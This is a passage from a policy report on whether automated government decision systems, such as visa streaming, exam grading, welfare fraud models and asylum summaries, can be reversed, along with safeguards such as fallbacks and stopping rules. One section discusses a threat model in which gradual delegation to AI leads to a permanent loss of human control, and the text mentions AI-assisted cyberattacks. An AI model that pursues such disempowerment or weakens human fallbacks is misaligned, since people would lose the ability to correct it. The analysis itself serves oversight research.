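More capable AI could also reduce the staff time needed to correct past decisions. Suppose 900 of 10,000 refused asylum claims rested on a faulty summary. Comparing every summary with its transcript takes staff two hours per case, or 20,000 hours in total. If a newer model compares them first and flags 1,800 cases, including 850 of the 900 faulty ones, staff need only 3,600 hours, but 50 faulty cases are missed. The Home Office could reduce that number by having a person fully check the case of anyone who asks. AI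 would save less time where people have to prove distress or illness, as in the second Robodebt settlement, because the evidence is often not in any file.

### Could many small delegations add up to a loss of control?

An agency that hands one task to AI can usually take it back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that if governments, companies and households all hand over thousands of tasks, people could permanently lose their influence over society, even without a sudden breakthrough or any AI system turning against them.

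The argument's premise is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it cannot ignore them for long. If AI does most of this work, the government needs its citizens less. Voting and protest may then have less effect, and institutions may gradually do less of what people want. Opting out is hard because a country or company that keeps people in charge of slow decisions may fall behind competitors that do not.

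Past administrative cases support the early steps of this argument much better than the later ones.

| Step | Evidence from administrative cases |
|---|---|
| Governments delegate tasks one at a time, without deciding on the overall change | Good. This is how the Dutch agencies automated |
| Agencies lose the people who could take the work back | Some. Indiana needed more than a year to move decisions back to county offices |
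| Pressure to save money makes delegation hard to refuse | Some. The IRS's budget already counts on having fewer staff |
| The state needs its citizens less and stops responding to them | None. This is extrapolation |
| Nobody can reverse the process as a whole | None. Courts, parliaments and agencies have stopped many single systems |

No government has automated enough of its work to test the last two steps, so they could still be true, but the cases cannot show that they are likely.

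Delegations that are each reversible on their own could become irreversible together. Suppose ten benefits offices each needed 200 caseworkers before they automated, and each has kept 40. If the software fails in one office, that office can borrow 160 people from the other nine and decide all its claims by hand. If it fails in two, they need all 400 remaining caseworkers, which leaves nobody for a third. Each office could truthfully report that it has a fallback, even though all ten are relying on the same people.

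This matters more if every office uses the same model, since a serious fault would then affect all of them at once. The Anthropic order similarly withdrew one supplier's models from many agencies on the same day. Other suppliers were available, so the agencies did not need their old staff back. A fault common to all the leading models would be harder to deal with.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI, and asks what mechanisms would carry society from one stage to the next. The question is fair, because "drift" describes where institutions might end up but does not explain why a government that still holds elections would keep a system its voters hate.

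The history of welfare systems gives critics of the theory some support. Public anger, lawsuits and audits ended many of the automated systems that drew the most criticism. But those reversals depended on journalists, lawyers and judges who understood the systems and could decide for themselves. If these people come to rely on the same models as the agencies they examine, they may be less likely to notice a shared mistake, though this is also extrapolation.

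A stronger objection is that more delegation might be good for people. If a model decides claims faster and more accurately than an overworked office, keeping people in charge harms some claimants too. Officials can also be unfair, as they were in the old Dutch student grants office. Human control is valuable mainly because it lets people notice and correct mistakes, and an office can keep that ability without deciding every claim by hand.

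### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI industry leaders publicly debated whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

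Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

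Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to public administration. Deciding whether Samira may stay in Britain is a task, much like driving one passenger home. But a model that helps decide every asylum claim in the country also influences what "a well-founded fear of persecution" means in practice, which is closer to governing. Dutch programmers gained the same kind of influence over student grants. The model would gain this influence if thousands of caseworkers accepted its summaries, even if nobody handed over control of the asylum system.

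On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Britain wants governments to agree on this principle, and hopes to reach an agreement called the Manchester Compact when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

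The proposal is mainly about advanced AI, and its effect on benefits or asylum offices would depend on the details. Incident reports could supply some of the dates that are missing for most automated systems, such as when someone first noticed a fault. Most governments can already promise "human intervention" if it only means that an official can switch a system off. If it means that people can take over the work, each government would have to keep paying enough caseworkers who know how to do it, which would cost much more.

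Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave a reason to consider the more expensive version. It said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham also told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. An attack can shut down a benefits system that no one has decided to reverse, and the office then needs another way to pay people that same week.

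## What has kept some systems easy to reverse?

Governments reversed some automated procedures within days because they already had another way of making the same decisions. Reversal was also easier if the procedure was still a trial, or if its mistakes took nothing away from anyone. But a quick reversal does not always last. The British Home Office replaced a visa tool with manual checks in August 2020, but had automated part of the work again by November 2021.

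### Exam grades in England

English schools held no exams in summer 2020 because of the pandemic, so teachers submitted a grade for every student in every subject. The *Executive summary* (2020) from Ofqual, the exam regulator, describes this as the grade the student would most likely have achieved if teaching had continued. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, partly based on how earlier students at the same school had done. A student whose teachers expected an A could get a B because hardly anyone at her school had ever got an A.

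Ofqual's algorithm lowered almost 40% of the teachers' grades, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. Ofqual dropped the algorithm four days later, and schools had the revised grades on 19 August, according to the official guidance *Taking exams during the coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (2020). Scotland had already gone back to teachers' grades on 11 August, and Wales did so shortly before England (Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*).

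Ofqual could act this quickly because the algorithm needed the teachers' grades as an input, so they already existed for almost everyone. Issuing them restored a working alternative and corrected the past decisions in one step. The original plan, which relied on appeals to correct errors, would have been much slower. Because the regulators expected appeals to catch the errors, hardly anyone reviewed individual results before their release, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. Ofqual's chair acknowledged that relying on appeals put a burden on teachers who were preparing for the new term (Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*).

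The fallback had faults too. Students kept whichever of their two grades was higher, which pushes results up even if both methods are equally accurate, much as a choice of credit scores lowers mortgage fees. Disagreeing with a teacher's grade was not enough for an appeal. Some home-educated students had no teacher who could grade them and had to wait for exams in the autumn or the following summer.

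Four days was also long enough for other organisations to start relying on the grades. Universities had begun filling places on 13 August, so the government had to help them expand and warned that some students might be offered a different course or a place the following year. If Ofqual had waited until the start of term, new grades would have been just as easy to issue but much less useful.

### The visa tool and its replacement

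From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green. A caseworker who wanted to approve a red application had to spend more time on it and justify the approval to a senior officer. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with only 48.59% of red ones, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020).

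The tool automatically rated applicants of some nationalities red. The Home Office chose these nationalities partly by counting "adverse events", which included refused visas. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and the tool rates the first group red and the second green. At those approval rates, the first country would have about 514 refusals and the second about five. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between applicants, but any refusals the rating itself caused would help justify the same rating the next year.

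In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove brought a legal challenge against the tool. The Home Office denied that it was discriminatory, but wrote on 3 August that it would stop using the tool and redesign the process by 30 October. This was quick compared with most lawsuits, though an official inspection had warned in 2017 that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool".

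The replacement started on 6 August. Staff read each application and checked four points, which Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, lists:

- the applicant had recently travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries
- the trip would cost the applicant at most 10% of their yearly income
- the applicant, or whoever was paying, had worked for the past two years
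- the stay would be shorter than a month.

Applications that met at least three points went to a junior decision-maker, and the rest to a more senior one. For example, a nurse who has a steady job and plans a two-week visit, but has never travelled and would spend 15% of her income on the trip, meets only two points, so her application would go to the more senior decision-maker. The check did not use applicants' nationality, although people from poorer countries would presumably fail the income test more often.

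According to Neal, the Home Office returned to using a list of nationalities for closer checks on 30 October 2021, a year after the promised redesign. In November 2021 it started using a database, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), that partly automated the sorting. CARS was still officially "interim" when Neal inspected it in the winter of 2022–23, and he asked the department to state its long-term plans.

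Neal found that CARS appeared to comply with equality law and to identify complex applications accurately. The Home Office welcomed his recognition that the old tool's ethical problems had been "designed out". CARS was still in use in October 2024, when a minister said that neither it nor the old tool used AI (Malhotra (2024), in *Visas*). In April 2025 the department introduced a version for refugees' family members (Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025)). Guidance on the student version says that it "uses basic algorithms" but is not automated decision-making (Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution*). That is true if the label only determines who reads the application. But if a "complex" label makes caseworkers more suspicious of an application, it also influences the outcome, as critics said of the red ratings.

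The pandemic made it easier to switch the old tool off, because few people were travelling. Before the pandemic, Britain received about 2.5 million visit visa applications a year. If the four-point check took two minutes, a year's applications would need about 83,000 hours of work, or around 50 full-time staff. The visa service had more than 1,400 staff, so it could probably have kept checking by hand if it had been willing to pay. The return to automation therefore does not show that manual checks were impossible, although the service was already short of staff when travel resumed, and demand in some markets was as much as 700% above forecast.

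### Amsterdam's fraud model stayed a pilot

Amsterdam spent three years developing Smart Check, a model that scored applications for social assistance to decide which ones staff should investigate. In March 2022 a council of residents and interest groups advised the city to stop, partly because the model used applicants' ages. The city removed some variables and went ahead with a pilot in 2023.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, dates the pilot to April to August, while Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives June to August. In November the responsible alderman decided not to continue, because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April.

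The model had been off for some time by then; the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* gives its end date as September 2023. Amsterdam therefore only had to decide not to restart it, and never had to switch off a system that its staff relied on every day. Staff had screened applications themselves until a few months earlier and could go back to doing so.

The evidence on how well Smart Check worked is contradictory. The city's evaluation found that it seemed to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people. Lighthouse Reports, which had the city run tests on the pilot data, found that investigations mostly increased and were hardly more likely to find a problem. This is hard to settle because the model completely replaced the staff's own screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

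Before the pilot, an early version of the model had wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as others. The developers corrected this by giving some past cases more weight when training the model. In the pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men.

A small pilot may not show whether a gap like the one between men and women is real. Suppose the model screens 500 men and 500 women and wrongly flags 50 of the men and 61 of the women, which is 22% more. Even if the model treated both groups equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women, a gap of 22% or more would appear by chance only about once in 2,000 times.

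Amsterdam's condition was very strict, because no pilot can rule out discrimination with certainty. The old method did not meet it either, since staff had also wrongly selected women more often than men. A better condition would have set the largest acceptable gap between groups and the number of applications needed to measure it, and would have compared the pilot with the old method.

Rotterdam dropped a similar project, an improved risk model, earlier in its development because the city could not rule out bias, according to the Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients*. The city also had other ways of choosing whom to re-examine.

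### Los Angeles County uses its predictions to offer help

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a model based on county records, such as emergency room visits, psychiatric admissions and arrests, to find people who are likely to lose their homes. Staff phone people the model identifies and offer them money and six months of support, which they can decline, according to LAist's *This LA County program can prevent homelessness*.

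The model picks out people with about a one in four chance of becoming homeless within 18 months, so most of those who get help would have kept their homes anyway. At about $12,000 per household, the county spends $1.2 million to help 100 households, and around $900,000 of that goes to people who would not have become homeless. In Michigan, a false positive from the MiDAS system meant an accusation of fraud and often a fine. As Dedyaev points out, the Los Angeles unit makes no decisions against people, so they have nothing to appeal. It also leaves no wrongful debts or penalties to correct later.

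People the model misses can still lose out, because they never receive an offer and don't know they might have received one. Some may find help elsewhere, since the unit works alongside prevention services that people can contact directly (California Policy Lab's *New Report Offers In-Depth View of LA County's Groundbreaking AI-Powered Homelessness Prevention*).

The latest evaluation is encouraging but does not show that the program works. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) compared 335 people who enrolled in 2022 and early 2023 with 1,285 whom staff tried to reach but who did not enroll. It adjusted for differences in age, health, earlier homelessness and other characteristics.

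| Within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled (adjusted) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a shelter or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% | −71% |
| Any record of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% | −14%, not statistically significant |

The 71% figure comes from small numbers. About six of the 335 used a shelter or street outreach, compared with an expected 21 or so. The people who enrolled may also have been better off in ways the records do not show. Someone being evicted, for example, may be harder to reach by phone. Dedyaev's statement that early assessments showed a substantial reduction in homelessness is therefore too strong. A randomised trial, which avoids this selection problem, began in February 2023 and should produce results in 2027.

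The unit is easy to switch off, which also makes it easy to cut. The county set aside about $26 million of temporary federal pandemic aid for it, according to County News, and expected the trial results in 2026, when the aid was due to run out. The results are now due in 2027, so the county may have to decide on long-term funding before it knows whether the program works.

Washington State's program for young people leaving foster care also makes no decisions against the people it serves. The legislature increased the program's support through ordinary laws in 2018 and 2022, and Dedyaev considers both changes relatively cheap.

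### Safeguards that would make other systems easier to reverse

These cases and the earlier ones suggest six safeguards. All exist somewhere, but governments have seldom introduced them to keep automated procedures reversible.

| Safeguard | Example of a rule that requires it | Has a government used it? |
|---|---|---|
| A maintained fallback | US agencies need a plan to stop failing high-impact AI, but a plan is not a fallback | Yes, the English exam grades, though Ofqual had not collected them for this purpose |
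| A pilot with a stopping rule | US agencies must test high-impact AI before launch | Yes, in Amsterdam, with a vague rule |
| A sunset clause | Most Australian regulations expire after ten years | Bristol let a contract expire, which had a similar effect |
| Contract terms on code and data | Canada's directive on automated decisions | Indiana took over equipment and subcontracts from IBM |
| Decision logs | The EU's AI Act, for high-risk AI from December 2027 | Australia used stored records to find the Robodebt debts |
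| Suspending a penalty during an appeal | US Medicaid rules | Yes, routinely |

**A maintained fallback** is a second way of making decisions, which staff practise often enough to use at short notice. An office might decide 5% of its claims by hand, chosen at random. This costs extra salaries, but it also shows how often the software and the staff disagree. A cheaper fallback for a benefits office is to pay everyone last month's amount again. If the income of 5% of 100,000 claimants has changed, 5,000 payments will be wrong, but all 100,000 claimants will have money for rent. This works for a month or two and doesn't help new claimants.

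**A stopping rule** is set before the pilot starts and defines what result will end it, such as a certain rate of wrong refusals. Officials who choose the threshold afterwards can choose one that their system passes. The main drawbacks are that the pilot must run longer to get enough cases, and staff must decide the same cases by the old method for comparison.

**A sunset clause** ends the legal permission for a system on a fixed date unless parliament renews it. The burden of proof then falls on the system's supporters rather than its critics. Reviewing the system before renewal takes time, and suppliers may charge more if the work might end early. If the agency has no fallback when the date arrives, parliament will probably renew the permission whatever the review finds.

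**Contract terms** can give the agency ownership of the code, a copy of its data in a usable format, and the supplier's help if the agency leaves. The agency has to negotiate these terms before it signs, because a supplier has little reason to agree to them later. Using them can be expensive, as it was for Indiana when it took over IBM's equipment and subcontracts.

**Decision logs** record the data and rule version used for each decision. If a programmer finds that version 12 ignored disability payments, staff can list everyone it affected. Storage is cheap, but the agency has to protect the sensitive personal data in the logs. The EU's AI Act generally requires organisations that use high-risk AI to keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for redress like Michigan's, which took more than eight years.

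**Suspending a penalty during an appeal** costs the agency only what it pays to people who then lose. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against a cut of $300 a month, each appeal takes four months, and 600 of them win. The agency pays $480,000 to the 400 who lose, and may recover some of it. The 600 who win don't have to go without the $720,000 they were owed during the appeal. Some people may appeal just to delay a justified cut, which raises the cost.

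### Three official rules on stopping or overseeing AI

The most explicit rule on stopping AI is a US government memorandum, M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems with significant effects on people's rights or access to services. If such a system does not perform well enough, the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it complies. If the agency cannot reduce the risks properly, it must stop using the system.

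Agencies must also test high-impact AI before launch, assess its effects, provide human oversight and offer people a remedy or an appeal, according to the National Law Review. They had 365 days to document compliance and must publicly disclose any waivers (JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*).

There is no clearly documented case of an agency stopping a system because of the memorandum. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had "no active non-compliant high-risk AI use cases". It may have stopped some systems, repaired them, or never had any that broke the rules. Agencies also largely judge their own compliance, and an agency that has completed every test and assessment may still be making many wrong decisions.

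Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* concentrates on finding problems. Its April 2024 version required departments to check a system's outcomes on a regular schedule and to keep its data traceable. A 2023 version also gave the government the right to have outsiders audit a system's components (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat). The secretariat amended the directive in 2025, so some of these details may have changed. If a department significantly modifies a system that it built or bought after 1 April 2020, it must reassess the system's impact, according to the Government of Canada. Like the EU's exemption for older systems, this gives departments a small reason to avoid modifying their systems.

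No well-known Canadian system has been stopped under the directive. There may be unpublicized cases, because a department that drops a project after a bad assessment has little reason to announce it.

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its results or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Public bodies that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so they cannot yet have obliged any government to stop a system.

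Being able to stop a system is of little use without a fallback. An official with no fallback on the day before payday will probably leave a faulty payment system running. The US memorandum has the same weakness if an agency's plan to discontinue a system leaves out who will do the work afterwards.

### Do fallbacks waste money?

Most automated systems never fail badly enough for the agency to go back to manual decisions, so most of the money agencies spend on fallbacks will go to ones they never use. Like insurance, a fallback can be worth having even if it is never used, but it can also be too expensive.

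The model of the reversal window can be used to compare the costs. In the earlier example, going back to manual decisions was worth €60 million to the agency, which lost about a third of its remaining manual capacity each year (d = 0.4), and the window closed after five years and nine months. If the agency spent €1 million a year keeping some staff in practice, and this reduced the loss to about a tenth a year (d = 0.1), the window would stay open for about eight years and three months.

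The table shows when this is worth the money. Amounts are in millions of euros.

| Year of reversal | Cost of reversal without practice | Cost with practice | Gain from practice | Spent on practice by then | Chance of reversal needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.5 | 23.4 | 11.1 | 2 | 18% |
| 4 | 49.9 | 35.9 | 14.0 | 4 | 28% |
| 7 | 66.2 | 53.1 | 6.9 | 7 | Never breaks even |

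By year 7, an agency without practised staff would keep the faulty software, because reversal would cost more than €60 million. An agency with practised staff could gain €6.9 million by reversing, but it would have spent €7 million to keep that option. On these figures, the objection is partly right. The fallback is worth paying for only if a serious fault is fairly likely, and it is best value in the first few years.

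But the model leaves out the period between the switch-off and the day the alternative works. Suppose each month without a working system costs the agency €2 million, and practised staff can take over in four months instead of 16. That saves another €24 million, and the fallback breaks even in year 4 if the chance of a reversal is about 11%. That break-even chance would be lower still if the calculation included the losses of claimants waiting for their money.

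An agency can reasonably keep a strong fallback while its software is new and reduce it once the software has proved reliable. It should keep at least a simple fallback for payments that people live on. A model that only selects claims for investigation needs much less of a fallback, because if it fails, staff can pick claims at random until they have a better method.
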